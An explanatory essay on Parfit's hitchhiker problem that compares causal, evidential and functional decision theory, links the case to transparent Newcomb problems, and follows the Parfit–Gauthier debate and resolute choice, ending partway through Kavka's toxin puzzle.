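# Parfit's Hitchhiker: Does a Winning Decision Procedure Count as Rational?

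## What happens in the hitchhiker case, and what does each decision theory advise?

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what it believes and wants. A traveller is stuck in a desert without money. A driver stops and offers a lift into town, but only to someone who will pay on arrival. The driver can usually tell who would pay and leaves everyone else behind, so people who would pay tend to survive. But once in town, the traveller has already had the benefit of the lift, so they gain nothing by paying, and nothing forces them to.

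Some philosophers hold that paying must be rational, since only people who would pay survive. Others hold that the rational act in town is to keep the money, and that the case shows only how harmful a reputation for rationality can be. This reflects a more general dispute about whether to judge an act's rationality given everything the agent knows at the time, or by the success of the whole decision procedure that led to it.

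### Parfit's original case

The case comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which opens by asking whether a theory of rationality can be self-defeating. It considers the Self-interest Theory, which says that each person has one supremely rational aim, that their own life go as well as possible. The narrator's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and promises a great reward for a lift home, payable once they arrive. The deal fails because he is "transparent", so a blush or his tone of voice always gives away a lie, and "never self-denying", so he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. He knows that handing over the reward once he is home would be worse for him, and that he would therefore break the promise. The stranger knows he would break it too.

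In this version, the man spends a night in the desert rather than dying there. He would have done better had he been trustworthy, yet he has made no mistake in pursuing his own interests. Parfit contrasts him with someone who steals whenever he expects to get away with it and is often wrong. The thief is bad at looking after himself. The man in the desert never chooses an act that is worse for him than another he could have chosen, but he loses the lift because of the kind of person he is.

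An obvious reply is that he should just decide, there and then, to keep the promise, since deciding would get him home. Parfit answers that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. To decide to pay, the man must believe that he will pay, and Parfit adds the assumption that he would believe this only if it were true. Any traveller who can make the promise sincerely is therefore someone who will keep it, and so is not "never self-denying" after all. (None of this led Parfit to reject the Self-interest Theory.)

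### The version with numbers

Much of the later discussion uses a harsher version of the case, to which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) assigns numbers. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride into the city if the agent will agree to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The dollars stand for utility, meaning how much the agent values each outcome, so the example doesn't depend on whether $1,000,000 is a sensible price for a life.

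The Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* quotes an earlier version of the story by Yudkowsky, in which the fee is $100, both parties are perfectly selfish, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who reads tiny, involuntary facial expressions. The same page describes the problem's structure as one where the agent must give up something later to get something earlier.

These tellings differ over what the driver bases her decision on. Parfit's stranger detects insincerity, which is a fact about the traveller's mind when he makes the promise. Yudkowsky and Soares also begin with a lie detector, but they soon restate the case so that the driver helps if and only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and whether he will pay is a fact about a future act. The difference matters if the traveller sincerely means to pay but would change his mind in town. A driver who could only detect lies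 would rescue him, while one who could predict his actions well would leave him in the desert.

If travellers know what they will later do, reading their present intention amounts to predicting their later act. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that their agents are clever enough to work out in the desert what they would do in town, and Parfit's assumption about true belief has the same effect. The entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* in the online encyclopedia Arbital is the most explicit. Its driver reads from the traveller's face the traveller's "helpless knowledge" of what they will later do, and may ask follow-up questions, such as whether they have really thought it through. Without this self-knowledge, travellers could deceive themselves into sincerely intending to pay, get the lift and still keep the $1,000, and the case would pose little puzzle.

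### Acts, policies and expected utility

Much of the argument about the case depends on whether one is evaluating an act, a disposition, a policy or a decision procedure. An act is something a person does on one occasion, such as handing over the $1,000. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way, such as trustworthiness, which others may be able to detect. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation that might arise. Yudkowsky and Soares describe policies as mappings from observations to actions, and the one that matters here maps "I am in town" to "pay". A decision procedure is how an agent gets from beliefs and goals to an act, step by step. Two travellers can share the policy of paying but use different procedures, if one keeps promises without deliberating and the other pays after a long calculation.

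The usual measure of how good an option is, for any of these, is its expected utility: the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Parfit gives a small example in terms of benefit. An act with nine chances in ten of bringing a benefit B, and one chance in ten of losing something worth twice as much, has an expected benefit of 0.9B − 0.2B, or 0.7B. In general,

EU(act) = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of P(outcome if act) × U(outcome),

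where P is a probability and U a utility. The two standard decision theories both accept a formula of this shape. They disagree about the small word "if".

Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act that would be the best news, given what you already know. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the difference with a story that tobacco companies once promoted. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that smokers get cancer more often only because one gene causes both the craving and the disease. Smoking is worth 1 unit of utility to you and cancer costs you 10. You think the chance that you will get cancer is 80% if you smoke and 20% if you don't. Under EDT, smoking has an expected utility of −7 and abstaining −2, so in this simple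 model a follower of EDT abstains. A follower of CDT smokes, because abstaining has no effect on the gene.

### In town, both theories favour refusing

Now put the traveller in town with the rescue behind them. This is the point of choice. Paying brings −$1,000 and refusing brings $0.

Followers of CDT and EDT both refuse to pay once they reach town. CDT judges an act by its effects, and the only effect of paying that matters is the loss of $1,000, since nothing the traveller does in town can put them back in the desert. EDT judges an act by the news it would bring. In the desert, learning "I am going to pay" would have been good news, because payers get lifts. In town, the traveller already knows about the lift, so the only news in paying is that they will be $1,000 poorer.

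The driver's 99% accuracy doesn't enter this comparison because it affected only whether the traveller would reach town, which now has probability 1. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, traces this to standard decision theory's assumption that the agent's perspective at the time of decision takes priority over their perspective at any other time in their life.

The traveller can foresee all of this from the desert. Someone who knows they follow CDT or EDT cannot honestly say that they would pay, and 99 times in 100 the driver detects the lie and leaves them to die. Either agent would gladly accept a precommitment, an earlier step that binds them to the later act. A contract with a large enough penalty for not paying would work, but the story doesn't include any such option.

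### Comparing the two policies

The comparison looks very different if the traveller weighs whole policies before the driver decides. The following calculation is this report's own, using Yudkowsky and Soares's figures and the added assumption that the driver is equally accurate with both kinds of traveller. She correctly recognises a payer with probability q, and a refuser with the same probability. Let D be the loss from dying and C the payment.

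A payer gets the lift with probability q and then pays C. With probability 1 − q the driver misjudges them and they lose D. Their expected loss is

qC + (1 − q)D.

A refuser loses D whenever the driver judges correctly, and loses nothing when she errs. Their expected loss is

qD.

With C = $1,000, D = $1,000,000 and q = 0.99, the payer expects to lose $10,990. Most of this ($10,000) comes from the 1% chance that the driver wrongly drives away, and the remaining $990 comes from the fee. The refuser expects to lose $990,000.

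Setting the first loss below the second and solving for q shows how good the driver has to be. Paying is the better policy whenever

q > D / (2D − C),

which for these figures is about 50.03%. At exactly 50% she is tossing a coin, and the payer does worse by $500, the fee times the even chance of owing it. At 51% the payer expects to lose $490,510 and the refuser $510,000, so the payer is already well ahead. Arbital makes the same point without the algebra: a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces is enough to raise the problem. The threshold does climb as the price rises. If the driver asked for half the value of the traveller's life she would need to be right more than two times in three, and if she asked for all of it no accuracy would make paying the better policy.

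The result does not depend heavily on the assumption that the driver is equally accurate about payers and refusers. Let a be the chance that she takes a payer and b the chance that she takes a refuser. Paying is the better policy when (a − b)D > aC. If the fee C is one thousandth of the value of life D, this holds whenever the refuser's chance of a lift is below 99.9% of the payer's. The driver can therefore be a poor judge of character, as long as she is at least slightly more likely to take payers than refusers.

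The two calculations use the same payoffs and the same kind of averaging but give opposite answers. The calculation in town takes the rescue as given. The calculation over policies uses the traveller's prior, the probabilities they hold before any of the observations in the case, under which the chance of rescue varies with the policy. Both are arithmetically correct, and the dispute is over which one bears on what it is rational to do in town.

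### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Decision theorists had been arguing about a closely related problem for years before Parfit wrote about the hitchhiker. The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

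CDT and EDT disagree here. The contents of box B are already fixed, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one, and a follower of CDT takes both. But taking one box is excellent evidence that box B is full. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the average payoff, weighted by that evidence, is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so a follower of EDT takes one. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus, and defends two-boxing in versions that someone could stage, where the predictions are only good enough for EDT to favour one box.

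In a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, box B is transparent too. The predictor fills it if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who can see the million learns nothing about it from their own choice, so EDT no longer has the evidence that favoured one-boxing and, like CDT, favours taking both boxes.

This has the same structure as the hitchhiker's situation. The predictor corresponds to the driver, and filling box B corresponds to giving the lift. The predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes, as the driver predicts what the traveller would do in town. Once the agent sees the million, or the traveller sees the town, each must choose whether to give up $1,000, although doing so would not affect the benefit already secured. Yudkowsky and Soares call the two choices precisely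 equivalent, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats the games as interchangeable, running one as a model of the other.

The payoffs bear this out, on the assumption that an agent who finds box B empty at least takes the $1,000 from box A:

| What happens | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable prediction, agent gives up $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
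| Favourable prediction, agent keeps $1,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Unfavourable prediction | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Every figure in the last column is the hitchhiker's figure plus $1,001,000. Adding the same amount to every outcome cannot change which option is better, so the two problems must have the same answer for anyone who cares only about these payoffs. The 50.03% threshold is also the same in both.

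People's intuitions differ between the two cases, and many who would pay the driver would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because the hitchhiker story draws attention to a death in the desert, while Newcomb's problem draws attention to forgone money. They also note that refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. This is a good reason to be careful with the hitchhiker case, since a reader who feels sure that the traveller should pay may be responding to a debt of gratitude, which a purely self-interested traveller would not feel.

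### Two doubts about winning

If payers do so much better, it is tempting to conclude that paying is rational. There are two separate reasons to hesitate.

Success may not show rationality. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis answers the taunt one-boxers aim at two-boxers like him: if you're so smart, why aren't you rich? He replies that two-boxers never had the chance to be rich, because before they chose, the predictor had already reserved the million for people she expected to choose irrationally. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes a similar point about air travel. People who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but it doesn't follow that buying a business-class ticket would make someone rich. By the same reasoning, the refuser who dies in the desert did not choose badly in town, because he never got there. The traveller who does get there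 and pays throws away $1,000.

Someone who takes this line can still admit that travellers disposed to pay do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* likewise states that in Newcomb's problem it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, although one-boxing itself remains irrational. In a 2026 exchange on the writer Schmied's blog, a commenter compared this to the split between utilitarians who judge each act by its results and those who judge the rule behind it. On that view, the procedure it is rational to choose does not produce the rational act. Schmied replied that defenders of functional decision theory make a much stranger claim, that paying is the correct act for a traveller who is already in town and knows the rescue is over. Survival rates alone do not establish that paying is correct at that point.

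The other doubt is whether "Follow the policy that wins" is useful advice. The calculation above was easy only because the story specified the two policies, the driver's accuracy, and that her judgement tracks what the traveller would do in town. A real traveller might know none of this. Perhaps the driver ignores faces and stops for anyone who looks prosperous, in which case refusing to pay does better. Telling the traveller to adopt the winning policy is then about as helpful as telling an investor to buy the shares that will go up, because it correctly describes the right choice but gives no way to find it. At most, the instruction would be a criterion of rationality, a standard that makes an act rational whether or not anyone uses it to decide, and not a decision procedure the traveller could follow.

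Resolving one of these doubts would not resolve the other. A causal decision theorist can follow all the arithmetic and still keep the $1,000 in town. Someone else might be convinced that the best policy determines the rational act, but not know which policy is best while the driver is waiting.

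## How did Parfit and Gauthier disagree about the hitchhiker?

Parfit thought it would be rational for the traveller to become someone who pays, but irrational for him to pay. David Gauthier, a philosopher who tried to derive morality from self-interest, thought that if it is rational to become such a person, it is also rational to pay. They agreed on nearly everything else, including that the traveller cares only about how well his own life goes, that he cannot reliably fool the driver, and that he would do better as someone who pays.

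### Rational irrationality

Parfit's main illustration comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to start killing his children unless he unlocks the safe. Ignoring the threat would be irrational, but giving in is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid getting caught. The man has a drug that will make him very irrational for a short time. He takes it, and the robber can see that threats no longer work on him. The robber now has nothing to gain by shooting anyone, and less to fear, since a man in this state can't call the police.

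In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) describes a man for whom it is rational to take a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. While the drug lasts, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit calls this rational irrationality. It can be rational to make oneself irrational, but the later acts are still irrational. Most decision theorists accept that such cases exist. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls it standard lore that being irrational is sometimes an advantage, and gives the example of a man whom nobody blackmails because everyone knows he would expose the blackmailer even if it ruined him.

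In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit calls the Self-interest Theory "indirectly self-defeating", meaning that people who always try to achieve the aim it gives them will achieve it less well. He denies that this refutes the theory, because if a never self-denying character makes someone's life go worse, the theory gives them reason to change that character if they can, and none to keep it.

By the theory's standard, nobody in these cases can act rationally throughout. Becoming trustworthy is itself an act, and in the desert it is the best thing to do. But a traveller who becomes trustworthy will later pay when he would do better not to, so he can maximise with all his other acts only if he fails to become trustworthy. Parfit answers that the traveller should take the combination that is best for him overall, which is to change and then pay, but that the payment is still irrational. Parfit is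 in effect judging the act and the agent separately, as the philosopher William MacAskill later did in criticising functional decision theory.

### Gauthier's principle

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tries to show that people who don't care about others still have reason to keep fair agreements, even when they would gain by breaking them. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, reduces the book's main argument to two steps. The first is that it is rational to acquire a disposition to treat similarly disposed people morally, because that disposition brings the highest utility one can practically get from dealing with them. The second is that once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

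Parfit accepts the first step but rejects the principle behind the second, that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it is rational to have. The standard Self-interest Theory applies the test of maximising benefit to each act, whereas Gauthier applies it only to dispositions and judges an act by the disposition behind it. On Gauthier's view, if being a payer is best for the traveller, then handing over the $1,000 is rational, even though it gains him nothing.

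### When constrained maximisers do better

To establish the first step, Gauthier compares two kinds of people in a prisoner's dilemma. In this situation, each of two parties does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. A straightforward maximiser cheats whenever she gains by it, while a constrained maximiser cooperates with those she expects to cooperate in return and cheats everyone else. The constrained maximiser gives up only the extra gain from cheating people who would have dealt fairly with her.

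How she fares depends on how well people can read one another. Transparent agents know each other's dispositions for certain, while translucent agents can do better than guess but make mistakes. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, presents the argument as succeeding outright for transparent agents but only under a further condition for translucent ones. Parfit's original traveller is transparent, and the one who faces a driver with 99% accuracy is translucent.

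The condition takes a few lines to derive. Let the payoffs be x for cheating a cooperator, m for mutual cooperation, n for no cooperation and 0 for the victim of a cheat, in descending order. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let s be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and e the chance that a straightforward maximiser takes in a constrained one. When none of this happens, both parties get n. The expected utilities are then

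constrained: n + rs(m − n) − (1 − r)en

straightforward: n + re(x − n).

The constrained maximiser gains when she meets and recognises another of her kind, and loses when a cheat fools her. The straightforward maximiser gains only by fooling someone. Setting the first expression above the second and dividing through gives

s/e > (x − n)/(m − n) + (1 − r)n / r(m − n).

Gauthier gives this condition in *Morals by Agreement*, though he uses different letters and sets the top payoff at 1. If agents are transparent, e is 0, so nobody can cheat a constrained maximiser, and she does better as long as there is anyone else like her to meet.

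If x, m and n are 3, 2 and 1, the right-hand side becomes 2 + (1 − r)/r, so in an evenly divided population s must be more than three times e. If constrained maximisers recognise each other two times in three, and straightforward maximisers fool them one time in five, the ratio is about 3.3. A constrained maximiser then expects 1.23 and a straightforward one 1.20. This small advantage disappears if only one person in five is a constrained maximiser, because the required ratio rises to 6. With the same powers of recognition, the constrained maximiser now expects 0.97, less than the 1 she would get by never cooperating with anybody, while the straightforward maximiser expects 1.08.

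The condition is easier to meet in the traveller's case. The driver has already done her part by the time he must pay or refuse, so she cannot cheat him and the last term drops out. If s is the chance that she takes a payer and e is the chance that she takes a refuser, the remaining terms give the condition already derived for the hitchhiker, which can hold even if she is a poor judge of character.

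In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) refines this model to allow for accidental exploitation but still finds it defective as an account of strategic choice. Franssen writes that it arguably covers only a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The derivation treats r, the share of constrained maximisers, as given, but if everyone chooses a disposition at once, that share depends on what they all choose. The hitchhiker case mostly avoids this problem because the driver's readiness to help people who will pay is part of the story.

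But the inequality supports only the claim that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, so Parfit can accept it and still call the payment irrational.

### Parfit's objection from threats

If an act is rational because it expresses an advantageous disposition, this should hold for every advantageous disposition, not just the ones we admire, so Parfit looks at threats.

Two transparent people live on a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats, and plans to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. The other can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer. She reasonably expects this disposition to be the best one for her, since the bomber can see it and will have no reason to threaten her. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. She knows he means it, but by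 Gauthier's principle it is rational for her to keep the coconut and die.

Gauthier at first accepted this, writing "We are unmoved" in *Morals by Agreement*. He later retreated, and Parfit spends much of his essay following him from one version of the principle to another. On the revised version, one must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made one's life go better, not just have had good reason to acquire it. The islander no longer believes that, so she can rationally hand over the coconut.

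Parfit then changes the story so that the islander would have died some time ago if she had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps because she would have obeyed a fatal order. In this version, acquiring the disposition did make her life go better as a whole, so on the revised principle she should again let the bomb go off. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so if she gave up one coconut, she would soon be free.

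To avoid this result, Gauthier could hold that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is still making one's life go better. That handles the island. Unfortunately for Gauthier it also gives up the traveller, because trustworthiness helps him while he is bargaining in the desert and only costs him money once he is in town. Applying the versions to the three cases gives these results:

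| It is rational to act on a disposition if ... | Pay the driver? | Die for the coconut? | Die for it, if the disposition once saved her life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| one had good reason to acquire it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| acquiring it made one's life go better overall | Yes | No | Yes |
| having it now makes one's life go better | No | No | No |

No row combines a yes for the driver with a no in both of the other columns, which is what Gauthier needs.

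Gauthier might reply that a truly trustworthy person cannot break the promise, so it makes no sense to call keeping it irrational. Parfit answers that the same excuse would apply to the islander. If she can't bring herself to give up the coconut, we may criticize her less, but that doesn't make her death a rational choice.

The robbery case is even harder for Gauthier because the acts in it are so strange. He replied that the drugged man's behaviour is what convinces the robber, so it benefits the man and is rational on any view. Parfit removes this benefit by supposing that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does. Burning his manuscripts then achieves nothing. But the act still results from a disposition that is best for the man to have at that moment, so it is still rational on Gauthier's principle. I find it hard to see how anyone could accept this conclusion, and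 the principle needs some restriction to rule it out.

Gauthier also argued for the principle directly, by claiming that people who accept it do better than people who accept the standard theory. In its early form, this argument started from the standard theory, on which we should hold whatever beliefs are best for us, and concluded that we should believe Gauthier's theory instead. Parfit gives a reply that he credits to Shelly Kagan. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two conflict, and if the standard theory is false, it can't be used to support Gauthier's.

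Dropping that starting point does not save the argument, because a belief can be useful without being true. Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality, and agreed that the reward would not make the beliefs true. Parfit's demon rewards the belief that only people called Bertie who wear pink bow ties act rationally. Similarly, if the driver takes only travellers who believe that paying is rational, they have an excellent reason to get themselves to believe it, but that reason is not evidence that paying is rational.

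Another argument came from Gauthier's dispute with David Lewis over nuclear deterrence. Lewis held that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Gauthier denied that "actions necessary to a rational policy may themselves be irrational". Parfit replies that the acts are not necessary, because the deterrer is protected, and the traveller gets his lift, through the intention or disposition that others detect. The later act is an unwelcome side effect. This reply fits a driver who reads the traveller's character better than it fits one who somehow tracks the future payment itself. Parfit returned to the dispute in Appendix B of *On What Matters* (2011), where he still defended rational irrationality against Gauthier's theory.

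### Gauthier's 1994 test

Parfit finished his essay in 1994, seven years before it was published, and did not try to address Gauthier's newest work. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gave a more careful account, in which he judges ways of deliberating and the intentions they make possible.

His main example, adapted from Hume, is set on a farm but has the same structure as the hitchhiker case. My neighbour will help with my harvest next week only if she expects me to help with hers a week later. By then I will already have had her help, and I am about to retire to Florida, so my reputation here won't matter. She is a good judge of sincerity and I am a poor liar. If I know that I will have better reason to break my word than to keep it, I cannot sincerely give it, so she won't help and I will harvest alone.

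Parfit would say that I should, if I can, make myself believe that helping her is rational, even though it isn't. Gauthier thinks this gets the relation between aims and reasons wrong. He argues that being rational should not limit what a person can do in the way that being weak or a bad liar does, since a rational person simply chooses among her possible acts according to her reasons. If those reasons come from the aim that her life go well, it is troubling that following them successfully would make it go worse.

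Gauthier traces the opposing view to a mistaken parallel between acts and beliefs. A useful belief can be false because truth is a standard for beliefs that does not depend on how anyone arrives at them. Gauthier denies that acts have a similar standard, on which an act is rational if performing it makes the agent's life go best from then on. He holds that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. An act is rational if rational deliberation supports it. Gauthier can agree that Parfit's demon shows that a belief about rationality can be useful but false. The central disagreement is over Gauthier's claim that the truth about which acts are rational itself depends on which deliberation serves the agent's aim.

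We still need to say which commitments to keep. Keeping all of them would be absurd. Gauthier imagines someone who sincerely promises to meet a friend "come what may", forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Keeping only the commitments that were rational to make doesn't work either. Suppose I offer $100 for something whose owner would have taken $50. My offer was a mistake, so this rule would let me take the goods and pay nothing, and anyone who knew I followed it would refuse to deal with me.

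Gauthier's solution is that I should keep a commitment if doing so leaves me better off than if I had never made it, even if breaking it now would leave me better off still. The $100 offer passes this test, provided the thing is worth $100 to me, but the foolish promise to meet fails. When a commitment fails the test, I should do whatever is now best.

Paying leaves the traveller $1,000 worse off. If he hadn't assured the driver that he would pay, she would have left him to die, a loss of $1,000,000. So he should pay, even if he discovers that she would have settled for $500.

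Gauthier reaches a different conclusion about threats. He imagines two farmers who share a lane to the public road. One proposes to stop helping with its upkeep, and the other threatens to let the lane fall into ruin if he does. If the threat fails, carrying it out would leave the threatener without a usable lane, which he likes less than maintaining it alone, as he would have done had he never made the threat. He should therefore not carry it out, and if he can foresee this, he can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier recognised that this undercut his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

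### Is the line between assurances and threats principled?

The two verdicts differ because someone gives an assurance in order to reach the situation where they have to keep it, but makes a threat in order to avoid the situation where they have to carry it out. A neighbour's defiance therefore gives the farmer reason to think his threat was a mistake, while arriving in town gives the traveller no such reason to doubt his commitment. This means Gauthier doesn't need a special rule against threats. The test also doesn't extend to the burnt manuscripts, because taking the drug did not commit the man to burning anything.

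However, the test separates commitments that turned out well from those that turned out badly, and some assurances turn out badly. In Gauthier's example, exchanging help will be worth 8 to me with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, so I expect 6.4 from it, compared with 5 from harvesting alone. My neighbour gets 10 if I return her help, 0 if I don't, and 9 if she never helps me. A promise to help only if things turn out well for me is worth 8 to her, so she declines it. She would accept an unconditional promise, but I can't sincerely give one, because in the unlucky case keeping it would leave me worse off than never having promised.

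The same thing can happen in the desert. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that another car is coming whose driver would take the traveller for free, and that the traveller will find out in town whether it came. The first driver takes only people who would pay whatever they found out. A traveller who would pay regardless loses $1,000. One who follows Gauthier's test would refuse if he learned that the other car came, because making and keeping the promise would leave him $1,000 worse off than never making it. The first driver sees this and leaves him, so his expected loss is $900,000. The test, applied to one assurance at a time, therefore does not always favour the policy that does best.

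Gauthier's remedy is to let people commit themselves to policies. The traveller can adopt a general policy of keeping his word, and he pays if doing so still leaves him better off overall than if he had never had the policy. But the same reasoning again makes it rational to carry out some threats. Gauthier accepts that a company with a profitable policy of retaliating against price cuts may rationally retaliate even when this particular retaliation loses money. Two companies could then face the same defiant competitor and the same costs, yet only the one whose past threats had been profitable would be rational to carry out this one. Gauthier excludes "apocalyptic" threats, which would lose more if carried out than the whole policy had ever gained, but that limit also depends on past gains.

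Parfit's islander is an extreme case of the same reasoning. Suppose she deliberately adopted her disposition to ignore threats, and would have died years ago without it. Even if she dies today for a coconut, she will have lived longer than she would have otherwise. By the 1994 test she should keep the coconut because her commitment has already given her more than she would lose by honouring it, which is also why the traveller should pay. Someone who wants the traveller to pay and the islander to live has to find a difference between them. The obvious one is that the traveller owes the driver something, while the islander doesn't owe anyone her refusal. Parfit himself allows that talk of commitment makes sense for promises but very little for threats. However, a debt to the driver is a moral reason, and Gauthier was trying to show that the traveller should pay without relying on moral reasons.

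The test also falls short of the standard Gauthier used against Parfit. He had objected to a theory on which a person who acts successfully on her reasons can expect to do worse than she otherwise could. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, takes up Gauthier's idea that the correct theory is the one that would best advance the aim of rationality if we obeyed it, and uses it to assess Gauthier's theories of 1984 and 1994. The 1994 theory has a weakness by this measure, because sometimes only a sincere apocalyptic threat would prevent a disaster, and a person who follows the theory's test cannot make one.

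Gauthier admits this, and concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee the best expected life as judged from every point in time. He still rejects his earlier view, on which the agent would carry out the threat because it had been rational to make it, since she would then be persisting in a course she could see was leading to disaster. Parfit makes much the same complaint about the traveller who pays, although the traveller loses only $1,000.

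## Is it rational to carry out a plan after its benefit has been received?

Gauthier's later test compares keeping a commitment with never having made it. Other philosophers ask a similar question about plans in general, including those that involve no promise. Suppose someone adopts a plan for good reasons and everything goes as expected, but the last step no longer looks worth taking. Does the plan itself give them a reason to take it?

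### Naive, sophisticated and resolute travellers

The hitchhiker case makes a short decision tree, in which the traveller chooses at the start and at the end:

```
In the desert, the traveller settles on a plan
└── The driver judges the traveller
    ├── She drives on: −$1,000,000
    └── She takes him to town
        ├── He pays: −$1,000
        └── He keeps the money: $0
```

The case is unusual because the driver's decision depends on a choice the traveller would make later. Before he reaches town, she has to judge what he intends to do there, or what he would do.

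A naive chooser adopts whichever plan looks best at the moment, without asking whether he will still want to follow it later. In the desert the best plan is to pay, so the naive traveller sincerely says he will. In town he compares his options again and keeps the money.

In *Sophisticated present bias*, Collins describes how sophisticated choosers who give extra weight to the present plan backwards. They work out what they will prefer at the last choice, treat that as fixed when considering the choice before it, and continue back to today. The method also works for a traveller without this bias. He sees that he would keep the money once in town, so he can't carry out a plan to pay and can only bluff.

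A resolute chooser, a term introduced by the philosopher Edward McClennen, plans to pay and then pays, even though keeping the money would look better if the chooser compared the options again in town.

How well each of them does depends on what the driver detects. With the earlier figures, and a driver who is right 99% of the time, their expected losses are:

| Traveller | Driver detects insincerity | Driver predicts payment |
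|---|---|---|
| Naive | $10,000 | $990,000 |
| Sophisticated | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Resolute | $10,990 | $10,990 |

Only the resolute traveller does well with both drivers, but the naive traveller does best with the driver who detects only insincerity. He sincerely promises to pay and then keeps the money, which saves him the $990 that the resolute traveller expects to pay her. This works only because he doesn't foresee that he will keep the money. If he had noticed what he did after an earlier rescue, he would have become sophisticated, and the driver would probably have left him behind.

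### McClennen's argument from better outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) attributes to McClennen an argument much like Gauthier's, that the rational way to deliberate is the one that best serves one's concerns. Someone who always chooses the act that best serves them does worse in cases like the hitchhiker's than someone who will stick to a plan they did well to adopt. So the best way to deliberate includes some resoluteness, and the resolute traveller is rational to pay.

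In the chapter *Connections*, McClennen (1990) describes resolute choice more specifically as a solution for people who have trouble choosing consistently over time because their way of evaluating options doesn't fit standard expected utility theory. But the traveller's probabilities and utilities can be completely standard, so the argument for his being resolute has to rest on how much better resolute travellers do.

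The obvious reply is that a past benefit is no reason to act now. Once the traveller is in town, he has been rescued whatever he does next. His plan may have saved his life, but that is a reason to have adopted it, and paying now achieves nothing further. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, reject any special norms for judging whole sequences of choices. They argue that such norms couldn't motivate anyone, because people face decisions one at a time, and that someone whose every choice is rational is beyond decision-theoretic criticism. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, raises a different worry, that strong resolution makes the agent seem like a machine locked into its plan.

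McClennen can answer that the traveller is completing a plan, not paying for a past benefit, and plans sometimes seem to matter in their own right. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose obeying God and saving Isaac are such different goods that neither is better, but they aren't equally good. Abraham could then reasonably set out for the mountain, and reasonably turn back at the foot of it. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because by then he has damaged his son's trust. A person who sticks to plans avoids that outcome.

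However, sticking to the plan never requires Abraham to choose something he thinks is worse. The traveller in town clearly prefers to keep the money, so his plan would have to override that preference, not just settle a choice that his preferences leave open. Bratman's *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005) asks whether a prior policy can ever override a current preference, using the example of someone who has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine but would now prefer a second.

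### Kavka's toxin puzzle

So far the resolute traveller has simply adopted a plan to pay. *The Toxin Puzzle*, by the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983), raises the question of whether he can. An eccentric billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you are free to change your mind.

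You would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars, but the billionaire pays you for intending to drink it, whether or not you do. If you plan to change your mind after midnight, you don't intend to drink it. The billionaire's terms forbid hypnosis, deliberate forgetting and outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or signing a contract that would give all your money to your least favourite political party if you don't.

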